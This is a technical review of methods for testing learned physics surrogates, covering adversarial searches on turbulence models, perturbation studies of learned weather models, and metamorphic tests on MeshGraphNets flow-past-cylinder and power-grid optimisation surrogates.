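A search takes 30 gradient steps. After each step, the program removes ripples too fine for the solver to resolve, makes δ incompressible and rescales it to 5% of the size of x, which matches the network's usual one-step error. The search allows states that the real flow might never reach, because a surrogate that runs on its own output soon leaves the real flow's operating envelope. A test confined to that envelope would miss the conditions in which the surrogate breaks down.

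The solver runs only after the search has chosen a state. It then computes the next four steps, which become the correct answers for training. Choosing and labelling all the states took about as long as two of the 48 passes through the training data.

In a small comparison, the researchers retrained the ordinary network on 66 states from the searches. With states from all three objectives, it lasted 76 steps instead of 13. With states from the freezing objective alone, it lasted only 10, because the network learns from those states to move the flow but not to limit how far.

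A search that maximised the distance from the solver's new answer gave 45 steps. The program ignored the solver's gradient, which Sun's searches needed to find large errors, so this result doesn't show that searching with a solver is worse.

### 674 steps in range, frozen at step 86

The full method adds training states from two other sources. The first is the surrogate's own rollouts, at depths of 4 to 32 steps. For the second, the researchers used the solver to find changes that the real flow either amplifies or strongly damps. They trained the network for 24 passes on ordinary data, then for three stages of eight passes each, adding one source per stage. Altered states made up 30% of the training examples in these stages.

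The table gives the median step of each event over three starting flows.

| Training so far | Energy leaves range | Freezes | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 13 | No | 13 |
| Plus states from its own rollouts | 674 | 86 | 86 |
| Plus states from the searches | 377 | 139 | 139 |
| Plus states chosen with the solver | 721 | No | 721 |

After the first stage, the model kept its energy in range for 674 steps, but it had frozen by step 86, after about four turnover times. A nearly still flow can easily avoid a blow-up, so the model looked almost finished when judged on energy alone.

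The searches were necessary but achieved little by themselves. When the researchers left the search states out of the final training set, the first failure came at step 396. When they instead left out the states from the surrogate's own rollouts, it came at step 54. Each of these results is from a single training run, whereas the figure of 721 is the median of five runs, which ranged from 705 to 784.

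### A longer run with the wrong small eddies

The next table compares the finished model with other ways of stabilising the same network. A model with an error of 1 does no better than predicting zero everywhere. Spread measures how far eight rollouts from slightly different starts have moved apart by step 200. Enstrophy and spread are given as ratios to the solver's values, so 1 is correct.

| Training method | Error at step 15 | First failure | Enstrophy | Spread |
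|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.50 | 21 | 932 | 0.03 |
| Random noise added to inputs | 1.28 | 29 | 576 | 0.01 |
| Training over four steps at a time | 0.83 | 89 | 32.6 | 0.45 |
| Cleaning up each prediction | 1.03 | 88 | 17.7 | 0.12 |
| Full method | 0.74 | 721 | 7.4 | 0.91 |

(The ordinary network fails at step 21 here because this is the median of three training runs, one of which failed at step 13.)

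Random noise helps so little partly because it barely resembles the network's own errors. Developers who add noise usually keep the original answer as the label. That label is nearly right for fine noise, which viscosity soon removes, but wrong for the larger-scale errors that build up in a rollout. *Adversarial Noise Injection for Learned Turbulence Simulations* had earlier proposed adversarial noise as an improvement on random noise. Dai and colleagues also tested whether more simulation data would be enough. With 984 new frames from ordinary simulations, about as many as the solver had computed for the altered states, the network lasted only 47 steps.

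The finished model had the worst one-step error of all the U-Nets on held-out data, 1.7 times that of the ordinary network. A developer who chose among the U-Nets by this error would have rejected the most stable one.

But the model was wrong for part of the 721-step rollout. The paper counts a rollout as drifting if its enstrophy is more than twice the correct value, and this model's enstrophy reached 7.4 times the correct value before step 200. The model's spread was about three times too large at step 100, so the good figure at step 200 is partly luck.

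The surrogate also stopped predicting the particular flow very early, with its error reaching 1 near step 20, after one turnover time. Two simulations that start 5% apart take about six turnover times to differ by that much. The comparison is a little unfair because the surrogate makes a new error at every step, but the gap is too large for chaos to explain.

The method helped the FNO less: it froze at step 35 instead of step 17. All the tests used weakly turbulent flow in a box, so they don't show how well the method would work for flow around an aircraft or through an engine.

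### Weather models and measurement noise

Learned weather models also take their own predictions as input. Two studies from 2025 searched for small changes to the starting state that would alter these models' forecasts. Both treat the changes as a security threat, since someone could tamper with the observations. For physical testing, it is more useful to ask whether the forecast should have changed.

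A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the whole atmosphere, which weather centres produce by combining new observations with their previous short-range forecast. The difference between that forecast and the estimate, called the background error, indicates how large the uncertainty normally is. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) used this error to limit their adversarial changes. For each variable, the changes had to average zero over the globe, and the added noise could be at most 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation. They intended the noise limit as a low estimate of what one satellite out of about a hundred could contribute.

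They tested GenCast, a model from Google, at 100 populous places on random dates in 2022. With the maximum permitted noise, the forecasts for two days ahead shifted on average by 30.7 m/s in wind speed, 24.6°C in temperature and 221 mm in rainfall over 12 hours. About a third of that noise was enough to produce a forecast of extreme wind or heat, and less was enough for extreme rain. A statistical test given the exact normal noise level would have detected about 3% of these smaller changes for wind and temperature and 0.2% for rain.

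That test measures only the amount of noise. In the atmosphere, wind, pressure and temperature depend on one another, and so do the errors in estimating them. The limits don't account for these relations, much as the limits in the heat exchanger study allowed a spike in a smooth heating profile. Checking whether the altered winds still fit the altered pressures might detect changes that the noise test misses.

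In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested another global model, FourCastNet, without using measurement variance. In the restricted tests, they altered only the temperature near the ground, either worldwide or in a patch over South America, and penalised extreme values and abrupt jumps. The worldwide change made a one-day forecast resemble the weather expected four days later. The regional change moved the forecast for South America but didn't reproduce the target temperatures.

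Arif and colleagues stress that their changes were smaller overall than random noise that hardly affects FourCastNet's forecasts. The worldwide change was 0.565 times the overall size of the noise, and the regional change was 0.105 times. But the noise covered all 20 variables everywhere, while the changes were concentrated in one variable or part of it. Where the changes occurred, they were typically 2.5 times as large as the noise in the worldwide test and twice as large in the regional one.

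### Whether the real atmosphere would respond

Neither study ran a physics-based forecast from the altered starting conditions, so their results don't show how much of the shift came from errors in the learned model. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, a search that coordinates tiny changes to more than five million values could shift even an exact forecast much further than random noise of the same size would. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) distinguishes plausible variations in the atmosphere from changes that exploit artefacts of a learned model.

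A rise of 24.6°C in two days, averaged over 100 places, is hard to believe as a real response. One altered forecast also looks wrong by itself. In a test that lowered the temperatures predicted for a 2006 European heat wave, GenCast forecast only 5 to 10°C around the North Sea, which Imgrund and colleagues call unnaturally mild.

They discuss running a physics-based forecast as a safeguard whenever the learned model predicts extreme weather. They object that this would miss a real storm that tampering had removed from the learned model's forecast, and that when the two forecasts disagree, the learned model's might be more accurate.

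These objections matter less for a test of the model's physics. The tester could run both models from the original start and from the altered one, then compare how much each forecast changes. If the physics-based forecast warmed by 2°C and the learned one by 25°C, a difference in their usual accuracy probably wouldn't explain the gap. The solver comparison in the turbulence study works similarly.

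### Measures for chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, even an accurate learned model eventually diverges from the solver, so comparing their trajectories is a fair test only until that point. Over longer periods, the tester has to compare statistics, and any one statistic can miss a serious fault.

| Measure | Fault it detects | Faulty model that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term error against a solver | Wrong near-term forecast | One that breaks down later |
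| Total energy | Blow-up or decay | One that has frozen |
| Change per step | Freezing | One that moves but drifts |
| Energy at each eddy size | Drift | One that produces random waves of the right strengths |
| Spread of several rollouts | Wrong sensitivity to the start | One that is right only at the step tested |

Random waves can have the correct energy at every scale and still look nothing like turbulence. The skewness of the velocity gradient, which was −0.51 in the simulations but is zero for random waves, can tell the two apart. Chakraborty and Chen likewise recommend reporting several physical measures alongside the error score.

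Long-run statistics are better for judging a finished model than for guiding a search, because the gradient of a chaotic rollout grows as fast as its errors. A search can instead look for changes that the surrogate amplifies much more than the solver does over one or a few steps, before chaos dominates. Dai and colleagues found that models with higher one-step growth kept their energy in range for less time, with a rank correlation of −0.93. They tested only seven models, but every model whose worst growth factor was above 2 failed within 76 steps.

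## Flow past a cylinder: deciding when a violation counts

Dai and colleagues had to rule out chaos before they could attribute the failures to the turbulence surrogate. Other tests need similar checks, because a correct program can fail a badly chosen rule. *Bug or not Bug?* (Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues, 2023) tested a program that adds two whole numbers. The rule was that multiplying both numbers by a constant greater than 1 should increase the sum. The program broke this rule on 1% of random inputs, always when both numbers were zero. Its sums were correct, so the rule needed an exception for that case.

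In June 2026, Li and colleagues published a procedure for screening such rules before applying them to a learned physical model. They tried it mainly on surrogates that predict the flow of water past a cylinder in a channel.

### The surrogate and three candidate rules

Most of these surrogates use MeshGraphNets, a design that Pfaff, Fortunato and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks*. The solver divides the channel into triangles of different sizes, and the network treats each corner as a node and each side as a link. In every round, the network computes a message for each link from the nodes at its ends, then updates each node's state using the messages from its links. After about 15 rounds, it predicts how much the velocity at each node will change in the next 0.01 seconds, and the program adds this change to the current velocity. On meshes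 with 1,885 nodes on average, one step took the network 21 milliseconds and the solver 820.

Li and colleagues considered three main rules:

- **Renumbering.** If someone lists the nodes in a different order, the prediction at each node should stay the same. This rule concerns the software and has nothing to do with fluids.
- **Mirror symmetry.** If someone flips the channel top to bottom and reverses the vertical velocities, the predicted next flow should flip too. The flow itself doesn't have to be symmetric, and the wake behind a cylinder often swings from side to side.
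- **Conservation of mass.** Water hardly compresses, so as much must enter each small region as leaves it. The divergence ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y, where u and v are the horizontal and vertical velocities, should be zero everywhere.

### Four conditions and six verdicts

A rule qualifies as an exact test if it meets four conditions:

1. It has a basis in physics or in how the software represents the data.
2. The case meets the preconditions of the transformation.
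3. The boundaries keep their meaning after the transformation, and the tester can match the new outputs to the old ones.
4. The tolerance is larger than the numerical floor.

If the second and third conditions hold only approximately, the rule can still serve as a stress test. If nobody can yet establish the fourth, the tester defers the rule. The tester rejects rules that fail in any other way. Rules that experts dispute, such as those about how warming affects low river flows, would probably not meet the first condition.

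Three language models that had not seen the conditions proposed 25 rules for the cylinder. A panel of raters screened the rules, keeping four, downgrading two to stress tests, deferring six and rejecting 13. The raters were also language models, so these numbers are only a rough guide to what human experts would decide.

Each run of an accepted test then gets one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
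|---|---|
| Pass | The rule holds within the tolerance |
| Fail | The model breaks the rule on a case where the rule applies |
| Skip | A precondition is missing |
| Out of domain | The transformation produced a case the rule doesn't cover |
| Numerical issue | The measurement is too coarse to decide |
| Inconclusive | The records are insufficient |

To separate a failure from a misapplied rule, Li and colleagues measure two quantities. The first is the size of the violation divided by the tolerance. The second is how far the case lies outside the rule's domain. For mirror symmetry they define this as

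D = m / (m + 1),

where m is the largest distance between a flipped node and its nearest partner in the mesh, measured in typical link lengths. D is 0 if every node has an exact partner, 0.5 if the worst one misses by a whole link, and close to 1 if it misses by many. Only a large violation on a case with little or no mismatch counts against the model.

The score has no calibrated cutoff. Other rules also replace m with different measurements, such as the imbalance between inflow and outflow, so a D of 0.04 doesn't mean the same thing for mass conservation as it does for mirror symmetry.

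### Mirror symmetry with the cylinder off centre

On the real mesh, the cylinder sits 7.2 mm off centre, and the worst flipped node lands about one link length from its nearest partner. D is 0.51, so the exact rule doesn't apply. Li and colleagues instead ran a stress test, matching each flipped node to its nearest neighbour, and estimated how much error the matching adds. The surrogate failed on all ten frames, with a median violation of 0.737, about four times the estimated matching error. But the mismatch behind the matching error might also have amplified the violation, as they acknowledge, so this test can't show how much of the violation comes from the model.

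They then built an artificial channel in which every node has an exact partner, so the exact rule applies, with a tolerance of one in a million for rounding. The surrogate's two predictions differed by a relative error of 1.10. Two unrelated fields of equal size would differ by about 1.41, so the predictions had little in common. Six trained versions of the network failed on all three inputs the researchers constructed.

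This is unsurprising given the network's design. MeshGraphNets receives the horizontal and vertical distances between neighbouring nodes instead of their absolute positions, so moving the whole channel sideways doesn't change the prediction. Flipping the channel reverses the sign of the vertical distances, but nothing in the design forces the prediction to reverse with them. Other designs build in such symmetries. Shankar, Barwey and colleagues (2023), in *Importance of equivariant and invariant symmetries for fluid flow modeling*, tested some on flow around a cylinder and found that modelling quantities that don't depend on orientation gave more accurate long forecasts.

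The violation is about a million times the tolerance, but that ratio mostly reflects how small rounding errors are. A harmless asymmetry of 0.1% would exceed the same tolerance a thousandfold. A bound on the prediction error is more informative. The true flow obeys the rule exactly, so if both predictions were within 5% of the truth, they could differ by at most 10%. A difference of 1.10 means that at least one is wrong by 0.55 or more on the same scale.

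The mirror violation of 1.10 seems hard to reconcile with the surrogate's median one-step error of 0.0216 on real flows. Li and colleagues caution that the two figures measure different things. The one-step error covers the whole velocity field, most of which carries over from the previous step. The mirror violation may cover only the predicted change, which is what they scored in their later tests with deliberate faults. A network can therefore have a low one-step error and still predict the change poorly. If the flow changed by 3% in one step, a network that got 70% of that change wrong would have a velocity error of only 2.1%, and a mirror violation of 1.10 in the change would alter the next velocity by 3.3%.

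### Is the symmetric channel a fair test?

The artificial channel has no cylinder and is unlike anything in the training data, so the surrogate may do badly there for reasons that have little to do with symmetry. Li and colleagues accept this and treat the result only as proof that the network lacks exact mirror symmetry. That conclusion is sound, because a network with the symmetry built in would pass on any mesh. But the 1.10 figure doesn't measure how large the asymmetry is in flows that engineers would ask about.

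The tester could avoid both the objection and the matching error by flipping the entire case, including the mesh, so that a cylinder 7.2 mm above the centre line moves to 7.2 mm below it. Each node would keep its number and its neighbours, so the comparison would need no matching. The equations of fluid motion guarantee that the flipped flow is correct, whether or not the cylinder is centred. The flipped channel would probably also resemble the training data. *MultiScale MeshGraphNets* (2022) describes a similar dataset in which the cylinder's position and radius vary from run to run. The 7.2 mm offset matters only if the tester compares the two predictions on the same mesh.

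### Why a correct flow seems to create water

The mass test has a different problem. Its measuring procedure introduces its own errors because it assumes that velocity varies linearly across each triangle, while real velocity profiles curve.

Suppose the velocity is u = x² and v = −2xy. The divergence is 2x − 2x = 0 everywhere, so this flow conserves mass exactly. Now take a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (h, 0) and (0, h). At these corners, u is 0, h² and 0, so it appears to increase with x at a rate of h²/h = h. Since v is zero at all three corners, it appears constant. The procedure therefore gives a divergence of h instead of zero. For h = 0.1 the error is 0.1, and halving h reduces it to 0.05.

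This is the numerical floor. It shrinks in proportion to the size of the triangles, so halving it takes about four times as many triangles. Li and colleagues confirmed this relation on nine symmetric meshes. They also derived a formula for the floor from the curvature of a known flow. On a mesh of realistic size, the formula predicted 1.337 and they measured 1.343.

The solver's own flow also shows substantial divergence on the cylinder mesh. Some of it comes from the measuring procedure, and some may come from the solver. *The analogue of grad-div stabilization in DG methods for incompressible flows* (2017) explains that classical finite-element methods relax the requirement of zero divergence. Li and colleagues haven't separated the two contributions. A tolerance tight enough to be useful would fail the reference solution, so they deferred the absolute test. They note that adding up the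 flow through the faces of each cell instead would make an absolute test possible.

In the meantime, the surrogate passes if its divergence is at most 1.5 times the solver's. It passed all 162 comparisons, with a typical ratio of 1.005.

This substitute is very weak. The program adds a small predicted change to the current velocity, so most of the new field's divergence comes from the old one. A surrogate that predicted no change would almost certainly pass. Surrogates can also learn their solver's numerical errors from the training data, as *The Symbol of the Surrogate* (2026) found in tests on simpler equations. A ratio near 1 may therefore partly reflect copied errors.

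Lowering the measured violation doesn't always improve a prediction either. In *NeuroForge* (2026), a study of flow surrogates, the correct field had a non-zero residual. When a prediction was already close to correct, reducing its residual could increase its error.

### Ten deliberate faults

Li and colleagues also put ten faults into the surrogate's program to find out which rules would detect them. They tested each fault 30 times, using five random renumberings on each of six trained networks.

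| Fault | Rule that noticed it | Runs in which it did |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow set to zero | Mass | 30 |
| Water moving at the walls | Mass | 30 |
| Output left in the network's internal units | Mass | 30 |
| Horizontal and vertical velocities swapped | Mirror | 30 |
| Mesh links scrambled | Mirror | 20 |
| Some mesh links removed | None | 0 |
| Predicted change doubled | None | 0 |
| Predicted change reversed | None | 0 |
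| Time step taken twice | None | 0 |
| Vertical component set to zero | None | 0 |

Checks using the mass rule detected faults in boundaries and units, while checks using the mirror rule detected faults in directions and connections. This could help an engineer trace a failure to its cause, but the evidence is limited. Li and colleagues created the faults themselves and describe the ones they caught as gross. The checks also missed the scrambled links on the two wider or deeper networks, a difference that testing only one network would not have revealed.

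A surrogate that moves the flow in exactly the wrong direction passes all three rules, and so does one that predicts four times the correct change. The second result confirms how little the mass test depends on the prediction. Neither symmetry rule can detect a missing vertical component, because renumbering or flipping the mesh leaves zero unchanged. When the fault affected 99% of the nodes instead of all of them, the renumbering rule did detect it, but only because the faulty code chose nodes by their numbers.

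An ordinary comparison with held-out simulations would probably catch several of these faults, including the reversed change.

### Applying the conditions to other models

The same pattern appeared in a network that doesn't pass messages between nodes and, in a small trial, in NVIDIA's version of MeshGraphNets, so it isn't peculiar to one program. Li and colleagues also applied the four conditions to air flowing past a wing at close to the speed of sound, which is a better test of the screening because it checks whether the decisions change when the physics does.

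| Rule | Water past a cylinder | Air past a wing |
|---|---|---|
| Renumbering | Accepted, passed | Accepted, passed |
| Mirror symmetry | Stress test on the real mesh | Rejected, because the wing meets the air at an angle |
| Zero divergence | Deferred | Rejected, because the air's density varies by a factor of 2.25 |
| Conservation of mass with varying density | Not needed | Deferred |

These decisions are physically sensible. The wing surrogate was trained only briefly and was inaccurate, but this didn't affect the decisions, because they depend on the flow and the measurement.

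On Burgers' equation and a heat equation, six FNOs passed all 24 tests of a sideways shift around a loop. The researchers rejected the same rule for domains with fixed ends, because a shift there changes the problem. The FNOs failed all 24 conservation tests, which used a tolerance based on the tiny drift in the solver's own data. Any violation above the numerical floor is real but may be too small to matter, so someone has to decide how large an error is acceptable, as Bombardier's experts did for the aircraft models.

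### Using a solver to admit each test

Li and colleagues judge a rule mainly by reasoning about the case. In *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*, Jagadeesan Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026) add a computational check. They test models that solve optimisation problems on networks, such as optimal power flow or the shortest tour through a set of cities. Each rule rewrites a problem without changing its solution, for example by renumbering the buses of a grid. Before testing a model, they solve both versions with a trusted solver and use the pair only if the optimal values agree and other checks succeed.

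The checks caught errors that reasoning could easily miss. Placing a new city halfway along one leg of the best tour shouldn't make the tour longer, but it can, because the solver rounds every distance to a whole number. A leg of length 5 splits into two halves of 2.5, and if each rounds up to 3, the tour grows by 1. The researchers had to discard 31% to 42% of these tests, depending on the number of cities.

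For power grids they admitted 6,370 of 6,385 pairs. The 15 rejections came from a valid rule about splitting a generator in two, on a grid where the solver's answers varied by more than the permitted one part in a billion. A companion study, *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Jagadeesan Nair, 2026), withheld the same kind of test on that grid because the two costs differed by about seven parts in a billion. The solver's precision limits how small a violation the test can detect, much as the size of the triangles does for divergence.

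Jagadeesan Nair and colleagues reran tests with about twice as many digits to find the surrogates' own numerical floor. The extra digits shrink rounding errors but not real discrepancies. Of 53 combinations of model and rule, 36 had only rounding errors. The discrepancies in the other 17 changed by at most 0.022%.

A real discrepancy still doesn't prove that either answer is wrong, because an optimisation problem can have several equally good solutions. If two predictions differ by δ, and the best solutions differ from one another by at most s, then at least one prediction is wrong by

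(δ − s) / 2.

For the cylinder, each starting flow has only one correct next step, so s is zero and the bound is 0.55, as before. Renumbering the buses of a 14-bus grid changed one model's prediction of reactive power, the part of AC power that supports voltage, by 30 MVAr. The solver's best solutions from 27 starting points differed by at most 0.0024 MVAr. At least one of the two predictions was therefore wrong by about 15 MVAr, unless the solver missed a very different solution with the same low cost.

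The researchers traced this failure to a feature that took its signs from the bus numbers, and correcting that feature almost eliminated the discrepancy. Untrained copies of the grid models, with random weights, broke nearly the same rules as the trained ones, so the models' designs caused the violations. An untrained MeshGraphNets would be a useful control for the mirror test, since it would presumably fail too.

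Such failures occurred even in models with small average errors. One model planned tours of 100 cities that were on average only 0.35% longer than the best tour, but rotating or flipping the map changed the length of its tour in 89.5% of tests.

Solver admission makes metamorphic testing less appealing, because a tester who has solved both versions could compare the surrogate with the solver directly, as Sun did. The extra work makes more sense when many models share the same tests. Jagadeesan Nair and colleagues, for example, used each pair of grid problems about 16 times on average. Comparing the versions can also point to the faulty part of a program, which an error score can't do.

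### What changes when an optimiser chooses the input

All of these studies apply fixed transformations to recorded, constructed or sampled inputs, and none searches for the input on which a model breaks a rule most severely. The four conditions would matter even more in such a search, because the optimiser would tend to find inputs where the measurement fails, just as the Bombardier search could lead to inputs where a trend reverses.

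In the divergence example, suppose the velocities are c times as large, so the floor on the same triangle is ch. With h = 0.1, an exact surrogate has an apparent divergence of 0.1 when c is 1 and 0.5 when c is 5. Suppose a faulty surrogate has a measured divergence of 0.3 at c = 1 and is exact at c = 5. A search for the largest divergence would choose c = 5, while a search for the largest ratio of divergence to floor would choose c = 1, where the ratio is 3 instead of 1. The search therefore needs to recalculate the floor for each input, which is possible if the tester has a formula for it.

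Testers can settle the first condition before the search begins. *Physics-Audited Agentic Discovery in Scientific Machine Learning* (2026) describes a workflow that first derives its physical requirements, then searches stated input ranges for severe violations without using reference solutions. In one test on a moving structure, the workflow's checks found a surrogate that responded to loads before they occurred, even though the surrogate's average error was similar to that of the model the workflow selected.

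The second and third conditions have to hold at every input the search tries. The simplest approach is to discard inputs that fail them, but this gives the optimiser no information about how to get back to valid ones. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded penalty in tests of self-driving cars. Its search controls another car and tries to cause a crash. The search receives a bonus if that car kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre, and otherwise receives a penalty that grows with the shortfall. With the same number of simulation steps, it found more valid failures than an earlier method that rewarded every crash equally.

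A search for mirror violations could use D in the same way, with a penalty that grows as the match between the flipped nodes gets worse. If the tester flips the whole mesh instead, D stays at zero and the search can vary the inflow speed and the cylinder's position freely within the operating envelope. The solver would then need to run only on the few worst cases, in both orientations. The difference between its two solutions would measure the numerical floor, and comparing them with the surrogate's predictions would show which prediction was wrong.
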